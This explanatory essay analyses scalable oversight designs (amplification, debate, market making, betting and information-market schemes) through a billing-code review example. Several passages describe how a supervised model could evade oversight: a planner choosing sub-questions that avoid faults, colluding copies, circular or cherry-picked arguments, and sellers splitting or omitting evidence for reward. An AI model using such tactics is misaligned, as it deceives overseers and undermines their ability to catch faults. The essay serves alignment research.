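Iterated amplification could make this gap worse, because it trains X to give Ruth's answer, "no serious fault". If X had detected the late reply by itself, training would push it to ignore the reply. Ruth could routinely ask X what she has forgotten to ask, and Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated X to suggest sub-questions. But X learns what to suggest from the same training loop, so it may well miss the same questions she does.

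The company could also ask about every pair of modules instead of searching for good questions. That takes 2,016 questions instead of 63 small tasks, which may be affordable if AI models answer them. If reviewers wrongly report a problem in 1% of sound pairs, the company will have about 20 false alarms to investigate. Covering every group of three modules takes 41,664 questions.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by expertise and leaving the task whole when the work doesn't split well. The model learns from specialists who cannot give the right answer but can rule out a wrong one in their field. For example, a payments engineer might reject the billing change because of the late reply, without knowing whether the rest of the change is sound.

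### How errors add up

Even if the questions in a tree are the right ones, any of the many people answering them can make a mistake. If each of the 63 answers in the billing tree has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99^63, or about 53%.

This overstates the danger in one respect, because not every mistake changes the answer at the root. If the only fault is inside one module, the report of it passes through six people, including the one who finds it, and the chance that all six do their part is 0.99^6, or 94%. But false alarms can start with anyone in the tree. If every mistake is a false alarm and nobody higher up corrects it, the tree will reject 47% of sound changes.

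Voting helps a great deal if the reviewers make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers answer each question and each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. All 63 majority answers are then right 98% of the time, for three times the work.

But some questions will mislead all three reviewers at once. In the table, each reviewer's error rate stays at 1%, and only the share of those errors that comes from such questions varies.

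| Share of a reviewer's errors that all three make together | Chance that all 63 majority answers are right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One tenth | 92% |
| Half | 73% |
| Four fifths | 60% |
| All | 53% |

If half the errors are shared, voting loses more than half of its benefit. Three copies of one AI model, or three people who have read the same persuasive explanation, could easily share more than half of their errors. *Universality and security amplification* describes a person who has a sudden destructive urge one day in a million. A large group of copies of that person can outvote the one who has the urge, because two copies are very unlikely to have it at once. Voting gives no protection against a situation that would affect every copy in the same way.

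Under good conditions, voting can keep a language model accurate over a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would be expected to fail after about 100 moves in a single run. They gave each move to a separate call of the model and repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. The system made every move correctly.

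If each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer, an answer accepted once it leads by k votes is right with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With k = 3, the accepted answer is wrong about once in a million times for p = 0.99, but 77% of the time for p = 0.4. Voting therefore makes errors more likely when the most common answer is wrong.

Errors were not fully independent even in this puzzle. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which often came from a run that had gone wrong, removed some of these shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues also had advantages that a code reviewer lacks. They gave the model a correct strategy for the whole puzzle, every step had the same form, and it was always clear whether two answers matched.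 Their result suggests that independent slips are manageable in large trees, but it provides little evidence about trees in which someone still has to find the right questions.

### When the model proposes the split

If people struggle to think of the right questions, the stronger model could write them. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) outlines such a method but does not test it. A strong planner splits a task into parts that an AI model of roughly human ability can solve and judge. The planner then combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is a score for correctness plus the scores of all the parts.

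A system can fail even when each of its parts works well. Mai and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must book a restaurant for a group. It has sound procedures for asking people what they like, finding a place that suits everyone, and booking a table. If the planner puts these in the wrong order, the assistant books every restaurant that anyone likes and only then looks for one that suits everyone. Mai and colleagues call the hope that good parts will combine into a good whole "part-to-complete generalization", and say that researchers still need to measure how far it holds.

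They suggest limiting how the planner can combine parts and having the weaker model judge a summary of the whole. They also advise against making the parts too simple, because the difficult logic then moves into the combination, where the weaker model cannot check it.

A more serious problem is that the model under supervision now decides what its supervisors look at. A planner could hide the double charge by proposing the same four questions that Ruth thought of and letting the helpers answer them honestly. Even without any intent to hide problems, a planner may learn to avoid the questions that tend to uncover them, because training rewards splits whose parts score well. The reward adds up the scores, so the planner may also learn to pad the split with easy parts.

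Letting the overseers write the questions reduces this danger but does not remove it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a model's answers also influence what a person asks next. If the model mentions that tax rounding was the hard part, reviewers may spend their time on that. The paper's protocol accepts a claim only after it passes a set of checks. Each check has a limited chance of letting a false claim through, and this limit must hold no matter what the model has said before.

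The approach has had some success where the model has little reason to mislead anyone. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) had a model turn a vague request for a website into a tree of small decisions. Users chose between options or ranked them, and could answer "don't know" or "don't care". The model revised the remaining questions as it went, then wrote a specification. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the specification met 55% of the user's requirements, against 36% after an ordinary conversation. But a standard coding tool that asked no questions reached 46%, so much of that gap reflects the conversation's poor result. GPT-5 improved more clearly, from 50% to 67%. Another language model played the users in most of these tests, and the questions concerned what the user wanted, so nobody had to find a fault that the model had left out of its tree.

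To catch a planner's omissions, the company could use the critic that Leike and colleagues suggest, a second model rewarded for each important question it finds missing from the split. The critic would have to know about late bank replies and have no reason to cooperate with the planner. The company could also audit changes at random. If the judge finds a serious fault in one, the company can check whether any of the planner's questions would have exposed it, and penalise the planner if none would. This works only for faults that the judge can find without the planner's help.

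## Which questions each structure can settle in theory

Even if every reviewer is honest and makes no mistakes, a market can fail to combine what they know. Take the fault in which module 7 sends a time limit in seconds and module 50 reads it as milliseconds. Suppose Ruth has read module 7 and Omar has read module 50, and that before anyone looked, each module was equally likely to use either unit. A contract pays 1 if the units differ. Ruth and Omar each know only their own module's unit, so each values the contract at 0.5, whichever unit they found. If the market opens at 0.5, neither expects to profit from a trade, and neither learns anything from the other's failure to trade. The price stays at 0.5, although their combined knowledge would show that the units differ.

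*Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) gives this example with two random bits in place of the units. A tree can settle it because the reviewer at the root asks Ruth for one unit and Omar for the other, then compares them.

### What a price can combine

Feigenbaum and colleagues work out which contracts can get stuck in this way. In their model, each of n traders knows one bit, x₁ to xₙ, and the contract pays 1 or 0 depending on all the bits together. In every round, each trader bids what they think the contract is worth, the market announces the average bid, and everyone updates. The price is certain to reach the right answer if the contract is a weighted threshold function, which means that there are fixed weights w₁ to wₙ such that

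contract pays 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 1

"At least one module contains a fault" fits this form, with every weight equal to 1. "The units differ" doesn't fit, because the contract must pay when exactly one bit is 1, which requires each weight to be at least 1. The sum is then at least 2 when both bits are 1, so the contract would pay when it should pay nothing.

The proof is by contradiction. If trading stopped at a price between 0 and 1, all the traders would have to agree on that price, whatever their own bits were. They could agree only if each bit were as likely to be 1 when the contract pays as when it doesn't, so the weighted sum would have the same average in both cases. But a threshold contract pays exactly when the sum is at least 1, so the average must be higher when it pays. With n traders, the price reaches the answer in at most n rounds. Some threshold contracts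 need at least n/2 rounds, so 64 traders could need 32 or more.

For every contract that is not a threshold function, there are starting beliefs at which the price gets stuck, but these beliefs have to be finely balanced. Suppose module 7 had been 51% likely to use seconds. Omar would then value the contract at 0.49 or 0.51, depending on what he found in module 50, and Ruth could work out his unit from the direction of his trade. But on a market with b = 100, Omar's trade would earn him an expected 0.02, while Ruth would make about 69 from the next trade. Omar would have little reason to trade, and if he did, any careless trade by someone else could hide the signal. Feigenbaum and colleagues assume that traders see the price with unlimited precision, bid honestly, look no further ahead than the current round, start from the same beliefs, and have unlimited computing power.

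Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, drops the assumption of honesty. His traders may withhold information or trade in the wrong direction to mislead others. He calls a contract separable if traders can never all agree on a wrong price. More exactly, whatever the starting beliefs and whatever price the traders might settle on, at least one of them may have information that implies a different price, as long as the contract's value is in doubt. For a separable contract, the price approaches the value implied by everyone's combined information in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader could gain by changing their own. For a contract that is not separable, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium for which the price does not approach that value.

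After enough rounds, the beliefs of an outsider who sees only the prices must settle. If they settled while the value was still in doubt, some trader would keep seeing a wrong price and could keep profiting from it. That trader's strategy would not have been the best available, so this can't be an equilibrium.

A contract is separable if its value rises with a sum of numbers that different traders know. One example is a contract on the other fault in the billing code, where module 12 retries a payment before module 41 has responded. Suppose module 12 retries after 30 or 60 seconds and module 41 takes 20 or 40 seconds to respond, with all four combinations equally likely. The code charges a customer twice only if the retry comes after 30 seconds and the response takes 40, so the contract opens at 0.25. The reader of module 12 sees 30 and raises the price to 0.5. The reader of module 41 sees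 40, infers from the rise that the retry comes after 30 seconds, and raises the price to 1.

Nobody in the tree asked about the two times together, so this fault went unnoticed. The traders in the market find it only because they both know that the two times matter. Both theorems assume that every trader knows how the separate facts determine the payout, but in a real code review, people often don't know this. Ostrovsky also assumes that traders already have their information when trading begins, so his theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will read module 41.

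The company could get around the problem of the two units by having one reviewer read both modules and trade on the answer. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) notes that changing the traders' information can change whether a contract is separable. The company could also add a second contract, on whether module 7 uses seconds. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) describes a similar case, an election in which an analyst knows whether the result in Iowa will decide the presidency and an Iowan knows who will win there. A contract on the presidency alone stays at 0.5. With a second contract on Iowa, the Iowan trades first, the analyst sees the price move, and the presidential price then becomes correct.

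This works when somebody has already thought of the useful sub-question. Otherwise the company might need many contracts. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts matter, which gives 1,024 combinations, and the company wants to know whether an odd number of the facts are true. Chen and colleagues' bound implies that it needs at least 511 contracts to be sure of the answer however the facts are spread among the traders. If the company knows who holds which fact, one specially designed contract is enough. For the two units, the contract could pay 1 if module 7 uses milliseconds, plus 2 if module 50 does, so a final price of 0, 1, 2 or 3 would reveal both. But to write that contract, the company would have to know that Ruth and Omar hold these facts, so it could ask them directly.

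Real traders may also fail to draw the conclusions that the theorems require. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), groups of three language models traded contracts that were all separable. In the hardest case, each trader knew the other two traders' bits but not their own, and the contract paid if exactly two bits were "yes", but all three were. The first trader sees two yeses, cannot tell whether there is a third, and leaves the price at 0.5. The others can infer from this that the first trader did not see two noes. The second trader also leaves the price at 0.5. If the third trader's bit had been "no", the second would have worked out the answer and moved the price. The third trader can therefore conclude that all three bits are "yes" and the contract is worthless.

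The models rarely managed this. In the two easiest cases the median market gave the correct outcome a probability of nearly 1, but in the hardest it gave 0.5, no better than a guess. More capable models did better in the three easier cases. In the hardest they still failed about as often, though more of their markets ended near 0.5 and fewer gave the wrong outcome a high probability. A company that relied on the theorem would get some warning from a price near 0.5, but it could not tell whether the traders lacked the facts or had failed to combine them.

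### Adding numbers two at a time

Hubinger's market-making scheme pools arguments instead of traders' private facts, so it has different limits. It trains one model, M, to predict a judge's final opinion, and another, Adv, to offer arguments that change the prediction. In the comments under *AI safety via market making*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tested it on a simple problem. M and Adv see a list of N numbers, and the judge wants to know their sum but can add only two numbers at a time.

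Debate, in which two models defend opposite answers before a judge, handles this easily. Suppose there are 1,024 numbers and one debater puts the total at 51,000. That debater must also state the total of each half, say 25,000 and 26,000, and the judge can check that these add up. If the overall total is false, at least one half's total is false too, and the opponent picks a false half. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up. The length of the debate grows with the logarithm of N.

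In plain market making, the judge has no reason to believe Adv's claim about half the list, because nobody challenges it. Adv therefore has to lead the judge through the additions one by one, which means 1,023 additions for 1,024 numbers. Shah attributes this to the judge having to reach the right answer from the arguments, whereas a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better.

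This is why Shah compared market making to NP and debate to PSPACE, two classes of problem in computer science. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger, so the advantage of debate is unproved in general. The example of the sum doesn't depend on whether PSPACE is larger, since it compares the lengths of two particular arguments.

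Later work has made the case for debate more precise. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, log s + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. Results of this kind still depend on a strong opponent who always finds the false half and chooses to point it out, and on a judge who answers the small question at the end correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgement as a black box that returns yes or no to each question, so its model does not include the possibility that the judge misreads a module.

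### Citing the market's own answers

Hubinger replied that market making can solve the sum in a single step if Adv may use M's answers to other questions in its arguments. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, Adv may point to the number. For a longer list, Adv may use M's answers for the two halves, x and y, and give x + y as the sum.

Suppose M gives the wrong answer for a list of one number. Adv can profit by pointing to the number, so training corrects M. Once M is right about single numbers, the judge will accept only the correct argument about a pair, and the same then holds for lists of four, eight and so on. In the end, Adv can profitably attack any answer except the true sum, which M gives immediately.

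The change gives the market a tree structure, in which M's answer for the whole list depends on its answers for the two halves, as in iterated amplification. The judge can then settle the same questions as a tree, but has to trust answers that nobody has checked.

Hubinger extended this reasoning in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which asks which problems a judge could trust a model to solve, given a suitable rule for judging and a model trained to perfection. He proves that market making in which arguments can cite M reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE. If arguments can also contain pointers to text too long for the judge to read, market making reaches every problem that a computer program can decide at all. He first placed amplification with the simplest form of HCH at PSPACE, then raised it to EXP in *Weak HCH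 accesses EXP*. These are lower bounds, so a better proof could change the order of the schemes again.

These results also assume a great deal of computing power. One commenter pointed out that nobody will ever train a perfect model if it would have to solve problems that no physical machine can solve in a reasonable time, so proofs about perfect models would not show that the models people actually train are safe. Another commenter answered that it is still useful to know what a training method aims at, but cautioned against taking the complexity classes literally, because they describe how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, whereas a person has fixed limits. A person can solve a tiny case of a problem that is hard in theory but cannot finish a very large task that is easy in theory, such as multiplying a trillion numbers, and most code reviewers have this second kind of difficulty.

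### Arguments that run in circles

Shah accepted that Hubinger's method works for the sum, but said it works only because half a list is always shorter than the whole. Other questions may have no such order. M might claim that 8 − 5 = 2, and Adv could defend this by citing M's claim that 2 + 5 = 8. If anyone doubted the second claim, Adv could cite the first. The judge can check that each claim follows from the other, even though both are false. Shah imagined the same thing happening with equations too long for the judge to check directly.

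In the billing code, M's argument might be that module 12 is safe because module 41 blocks duplicate charges, and that module 41 is safe because module 12 never sends a payment twice. Each claim, if true, would be a good reason to believe the other.

HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, has the same flaw. In Shah's example, someone is asked "what is 100 + 100?" and asks a second person "what is 2 × 100?" The second person asks a third "what is 100 + 100?" The third has no helpers left and answers 150, which everyone above repeats. Adding more levels does not help if people keep rephrasing the question instead of making it smaller. Hubinger agreed that amplification needs smaller sub-questions. Without them, several different sets of answers can each be self-consistent, and whatever selects among them has a lot of influence over the result. He thought a judge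 could in principle insist on smaller questions for anything a computer can work out. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice.

Debate has some protection against circular arguments, because the judge sees the whole path from the first claim to the last, and the opponent can point out that it returns to its starting point. This fails if the circle is longer than the debate. Another participant in the discussion suggested making debaters give up part of their score each time they take a disputed claim down a level. A debater with a sound argument regains those points by winning at the bottom level. A debater with a circular argument never reaches the bottom, so they either keep losing points or leave the claim unsupported, in which case the judge ignores it.

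The company could do something similar in a tree by requiring every sub-question to cover fewer modules than the question above it. That would rule out the circular reasoning between modules 12 and 41, because neither module could be the reason for trusting the other. It would also force someone to consider the two modules together, since no smaller question covers how they interact.

Even where the questions get smaller, the judge must keep to the rule. Shah gave the example of an Adv that says it picked two of 100 numbers at random, found 20 and 30, and therefore estimates the sum at 2,500. It actually chose two of the largest numbers, and the true sum is about 1,000. If the judge moves even slightly towards 2,500, Adv earns a reward for its false claim. Hubinger answered that the reward disappears in the long run if some further argument would change the judge's mind back, but Shah noted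 that this argument also has to fit into the time available.

### An arguer who profits at every step

Shah also worried that training might never lead M to the truth. In his example, M and Adv can see a whole row of coins, but the judge sees only the coins that Adv reveals, one per round. The judge estimates the total number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half the number of coins still hidden.

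Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and there are ten rounds. The judge's estimate starts at 500. After ten coins, it must lie between 495 and 505, and it will average 501 if Adv picks coins at random. M's task is to predict the judge's estimate, so M learns to output about 501, even though it can determine that the correct answer is 600.

Adv earns something in every round. Each new coin moves the judge's estimate up or down by 0.5, and M's prediction moves by about as much because M cannot predict which coin Adv will pick. Adv would earn nothing if M output the true number at the start and never changed it. Shah suspected that even with enough rounds to reveal every coin, Adv would learn to reveal nothing some of the time, so that M could never predict with certainty what the judge would end up seeing.

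Hubinger replied that an Adv which does this is not myopic in the sense he needs, which is that Adv chooses the best argument against the current M without regard to how Adv's behavior has shaped M's predictions. Shah asked how anyone would train such a model. Hubinger suggested a training method that rewards only the current step, together with checks on the model's internal workings, and said it was unknown whether this would succeed. The judge could also avoid the problem by treating the coins like the sum and accepting only arguments that combine M's counts for two halves of the row. This again requires the judge to know the right rule, and Shah did not expect people to find one for every question.

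Shah thought that debate and iterated amplification would both reach the truth about the coins with unlimited training. In market making, honest reporting by M doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because M can predict the judge perfectly and still give an answer it could have known was wrong.

### How much a crowd adds

A company can avoid most of this reasoning about other people's reasoning by taking a simple vote. Suppose 101 evaluators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On average 60.6 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls about two standard deviations or more below average, so it is right about 98% of the time. The evaluators don't need to be clever, but they do have to vote honestly, and the result depends heavily on their mistakes being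 independent.

When the correlation between two evaluators' mistakes is 0, an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other, and when it is 1, they are always wrong together. If every pair among n evaluators has correlation r, their average vote is as variable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. For 101 evaluators and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 101/51, or about two independent votes.

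| Correlation between any two evaluators | Effective votes from 101 evaluators | Effective votes from 1,001 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Once the correlation is 0.1, adding another 900 evaluators is worth less than one more independent vote.

The number of effective votes does not determine how often the majority is right, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose that each of 101 evaluators is right 60% of the time. If they all copy one evaluator half the time and judge independently otherwise, the correlation between their votes is 0.5 and the majority is right about 79% of the time. The correlation is also about 0.5 if they always judge independently, but 60% of the questions are straightforward, so that each evaluator gets them right 88% of the time, and the other 40% are misleading,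 so that each gets them right only 18% of the time. In that case the majority is right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single evaluator.

Reviewers who have all read the same persuasive write-up are closer to the second case. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real evaluators' errors are correlated.

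A market does not remove the problem. Ostrovsky's theorem holds for any pattern of correlation, but it assumes that the traders know the pattern and allow for it. Suppose "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, and 86 of the 101 evaluators say "yes". Traders who treated the 101 opinions as independent would push the price almost to 1. If some questions are misleading in the way just described, the right price is about 0.60. A trader who recognised that the question was misleading could profit by betting against the crowd, provided the judge who settles the bet was not misled too. Splitting the question into parts can also help, if the evaluators find the parts less misleading than the whole.

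## Designs that put bets on sub-questions

In the billing tree, reviewers carry out all 63 tasks whether or not anyone doubts the answers. A company could avoid much of that work by taking bets on each sub-question and asking the judge to look only where the bettors disagree. *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2014) describes a scheme of this kind, intended to let an overseer with little time delegate decisions to very intelligent machines.

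### Betting on what the judge will believe

Alice and Bob are experts who disagree, and Judy, the judge, has too little time and background to follow their whole argument. Before hearing any of it, she asks them to bet on whom she would side with if she heard it. If one of them won't bet, she can treat the matter as settled.

If both will bet, Judy looks at the odds. Suppose each side thinks it has a 0.6 chance of convincing her, so it will pay up to 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if it wins. Judy sells 60 contracts to each side, collects 72 and pays the winner 60, so she keeps 12. If a minute of her time is worth 1 and the argument takes less than 12 minutes to hear, the money she makes from their disagreement more than covers her time. Her profit is the same whichever way she decides, so it gives her no reason to favour either side.

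Judy finds the right stakes by raising them. Very small bets reveal little, because Alice would risk ten cents to win one cent if that helped her convince Judy. As the stakes rise, such bets get expensive. Either Alice and Bob end up at nearly the same odds, which Judy can adopt without hearing the argument, or the gap between their odds grows large enough to pay for her time. Judy has to know roughly how long the hearing will take, and Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could bet on that as well.

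Every intermediate claim works the same way. If Alice summarises a study, Bob can offer a summary he thinks is fairer, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful in the original argument. Judy must read each claim as she would have understood it at the start. If Bob says an algorithm is "efficient", he can't win by explaining later that the word has a technical meaning, unless Judy would have taken it that way anyway.

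Alice and Bob also have a reason to avoid taking their disputes to Judy, because in the example above they lose 12 between them whatever she decides. They would do better to pay her 3 for her opinion on one key point, or to look up the answer together, and then agree on the odds.

### Counting the trees of North America

Christiano illustrates the scheme with a dispute about how many trees there are in North America. Judy knows nothing about the subject, and in the simplest case Alice and Bob know all the facts. Suppose the true number is 300 billion and Alice says 400 billion. She also has to give figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico that add up to 400 billion, so at least one of them is too high. If the American figure is too high, Bob disputes it, and Alice has to say how many of those trees are on each side of the Mississippi. The three countries cover about 2.2 billion hectares,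 so halving the area 31 times leaves a plot of about one hectare, where Judy can count the trees herself.

A debate about the sum of a long list follows the same kind of path, but bets can settle it without going through the steps. Alice expects Judy to count correctly, so she won't bet on a false figure for the last plot. Her figure for the area twice that size depends on it, so she won't bet on a false figure there either, and the same reasoning applies to each larger area, up to the total. Bob offers to bet on 300 billion, Alice declines, and Judy accepts his number without counting anything. The possibility of a single count is enough to deter a false figure anywhere among the two billion, because a false total requires a false figure somewhere and Bob can find it.

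The threat is weaker if Judy makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time at each of the 31 levels, and one wrong verdict is enough to save Alice's false total. Alice then has a 27% chance of success and can profitably bet on that total at any price below 0.27. Dividing each area into ten parts would reduce the levels to ten and Alice's chance to about 10%, but Judy would have to check longer sums.

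In a real dispute, Alice and Bob would know different things, and they would probably compare several estimation methods instead of dividing up a map. Judy can use any figure they agree on. Where they still disagree, each is confident but not certain of winning.

This scheme depends on having an expert like Bob. When a commenter suggested that two experts might cooperate to mislead Judy, Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of them argues for the truth. When there are more possible answers than experts, he relies on enough experts wanting to defend the truth for its own sake. That is a strong assumption if the experts are copies of the model being supervised.

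In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, an Arbital post, Christiano applies the idea to ten programs, of which one or two are probably helpful and the others may be malicious. Any program can propose an action and claim that the overseer would approve of it, and any other program can challenge the claim. If the challenge succeeds, the overseer drops the action and the proposer compensates the challenger. Helpful programs should therefore gain points whenever malicious ones interfere. Christiano guessed that this would work if and only if the arguments worked. He thought collusion would be a significant concern if the programs' only goal were to collect points.

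### Paying with the judge's time

The commenter who worried about experts cooperating also objected that the odds would reflect which expert was richer and could take more risk. Christiano's solution replaces money with "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. The points she hands out at the start represent all the time she is willing to spend, and an expert who runs out can't make any more claims.

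Suppose Judy hands out 600 points, or ten hours of her time, for an argument that involves 100 claims of similar importance. Christiano's rule of thumb is that with N such claims, the stake on each should be no more than 1/√N of the total, which is 60 points here. The stakes can then add up to 6,000 points, so Judy's ten hours can cover claims that would take her a hundred hours to examine. If each claim rests on another 100 claims, with stakes a tenth as large, her ten hours can cover claims that would take her a thousand hours.

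The rule uses a square root because the standard deviation of an expert's winnings grows with the square root of the number of bets. After 100 coin-flip bets of equal size, it is ten times the stake. With stakes of 60 points that is 600, as much as the whole pool, so an honest expert could easily go bankrupt by chance. Christiano's rule is therefore best read as an upper limit. Stakes of 12 points would reduce the standard deviation to 120, but Judy's ten hours would then cover only twenty hours of claims.

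Using points doesn't remove every reason to avoid a bet. One reader of Christiano's post would hesitate to offer odds of 80 to 1 on a claim they were 99% sure of, because anyone who took the other side might well know something they didn't. A weak overseer has even more reason to hesitate when a stronger model wants to bet. If the overseer declines, Judy will treat the model's claim as settled.

### Paying for each change of mind

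In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace proposed a way to get the truth from a single expert whom nobody contradicts. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a seller has a great deal of evidence about it. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the seller decides which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer. Grace suggests paying the seller every time the buyer's opinion changes within a set period. A seller who stopped while the buyer was still wrong would miss a payment, because the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind again.

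The buyer could cheat by listening to everything and never admitting to a change of mind. To prevent this, the buyer promises to act on the official opinion when the period ends, or to bet on it. For example, the company might promise to release the billing change if its official opinion on Friday is that the code is sound. The seller need not share or even understand the buyer's values, so Grace thinks the scheme would also work for questions about what one ought to do.

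*AI safety via market making* reports that Christiano eventually rejected this scheme because a far-sighted seller would cut the information into arbitrarily small pieces to earn the most money. For example, Adv's three arguments about the billing change moved the estimated probability that the code is sound from 0.80 to 0.10, back up to 0.70, and then down to 0.05.

A seller can change the company's mind three times by presenting the three arguments one at a time, but only once by presenting them together. Besides paying more, the company may release faulty code, because if it has time for only two messages, the seller earns most by sending the first argument and then the second. Grace assumes that there is always time for the remaining evidence.

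Paying for the size of each change doesn't solve the problem. The seller would earn 0.75 for moving the estimate from 0.80 to 0.05 in one step, but 1.95 for doing it in three. Splitting the evidence earns the seller more only when the pieces move the estimate in different directions, since two steps in the same direction earn the same as one larger step. Evidence on a hard question usually points both ways. In the example of 1,000 coins with 600 heads, a buyer who counts each hidden coin as half a head would pay 100 to see all the coins at once, and 500 to see them one by one.

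To address this, Hubinger suggests training a myopic seller, which ignores future payments. *Adversarial collaboration*, also on Arbital and written by Christiano drawing on discussions with Grace, suggests replacing the seller instead. One team proposes a plan, and a rival team tries to convince the employer that it has serious flaws. If the employer rejects the plan, a new team writes the next one, so nobody gains from submitting a bad plan first. If the rival team insists that a flaw is serious but too subtle to explain, the employer can drop the plan and pay no reward. Using a new team helps only if it doesn't care what the old one earns, which may not be true if the two are copies of the same model.

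### Selling a claim without its context

A seller who expects only one payment is tempted instead to leave things out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer initially assigns an event a probability of 0.1. A true claim raises this to 0.4, but the claim and its context together raise it only to 0.2. In the billing code, the event might be a serious fault. The claim might be that module 12 retries payments too early, and the context might be that the bank rejects most duplicates.

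Suppose the buyer values information by how much it improves the expected logarithmic score, judged by what the buyer believes after hearing it. The two options are then worth:

claim alone: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.311

claim with context: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044

Both values are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The seller earns seven times as much by hiding the context. The paper compares ln(0.4/0.1) with ln(0.2/0.1), the gains if the event happens, and also concludes that hiding the context earns more.

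The buyer's estimate of 0.4 already allows for weakening context, which a claim like this has one time in three in the paper's figures. If the buyer knew that the seller had checked the context, the buyer could infer from the seller's silence that the context weakened the claim, because a seller with favourable context could have raised the estimate to 0.5 and earned more. But someone reading a stronger model's work often doesn't know what context there was to check.

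A rival who knows that the bank rejects most duplicates can profit by telling the buyer. Moving the estimate from 0.4 to 0.2 earns the rival an expected 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.09. But the rival's correction might be misleading too, so the buyer needs a way to decide which corrections to buy.

### Buying information about information

People can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, avoids this problem by having a language model inspect the offers on the buyer's behalf. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain that the model can forget whatever it doesn't buy. But a model that inspects the claim about module 12 still sees it without its context.

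Their recursive inspection protocol lets the inspecting model go back to the market and ask for information about the offers. It can then ask for information about those answers, and so on down to a fixed depth. The model buys from the deepest level upwards and can use everything it has bought in its remaining decisions.

The paper uses a food example to show why the buyer must keep everything. The buyer is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another the fact that rice is unhealthy. At the next level, a third seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used this third fact only to decide which of the first two to buy, and then discarded it, the best choice left would be rice. A buyer who keeps it can choose boiled legumes, which are better.

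According to the main theorem, a rational buyer who doesn't yet know what the sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with recursive inspection as with any other procedure in which advice must be bought before it can influence a decision. The purchases may still look wasteful in hindsight, because a buyer who already knew which fact mattered could have bought it without the advice that led to it.

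The theorem takes the sellers' offers as given. If nobody who knows how the bank treats duplicates finds it worthwhile to offer that fact, the buyer won't learn it through further levels of inspection. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a server that runs the protocol, but they report no experiments on whether buyers make better decisions with it.

In an ordinary prediction market, traders have little reason to fund such sub-questions. If Ruth subsidised a side market on how long module 41 takes to respond, its price would be public and every trader on the main question could use it. *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* gives this as the reason there are no "deep" prediction markets, in which traders would pay for further markets on questions relevant to their bets. In the recursive protocol, only the buyer who pays for an answer gets to use it.

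### Setting the payments at the end

The protocol suits sellers who already have the information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different mechanism for training a model that has to generate it, which generalises Hubinger's market making beyond yes-or-no questions. Copies of the model take turns either adding a message or stopping. Once no copy adds another message, the evaluator uses everything learned by the end to work out how much each message improved the decision.

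In the example of the claim and its context, the final probability is 0.2. Judged by that probability, the claim made the estimate worse by moving it from 0.1 to 0.4, so the claim earns 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.047. The table compares this rule with paying for each message as it arrives.

| What the seller does | Earnings if paid message by message | Earnings if paid at the end |
|---|---|---|
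| Gives the claim, and nobody corrects it | 0.311 | 0.311 |
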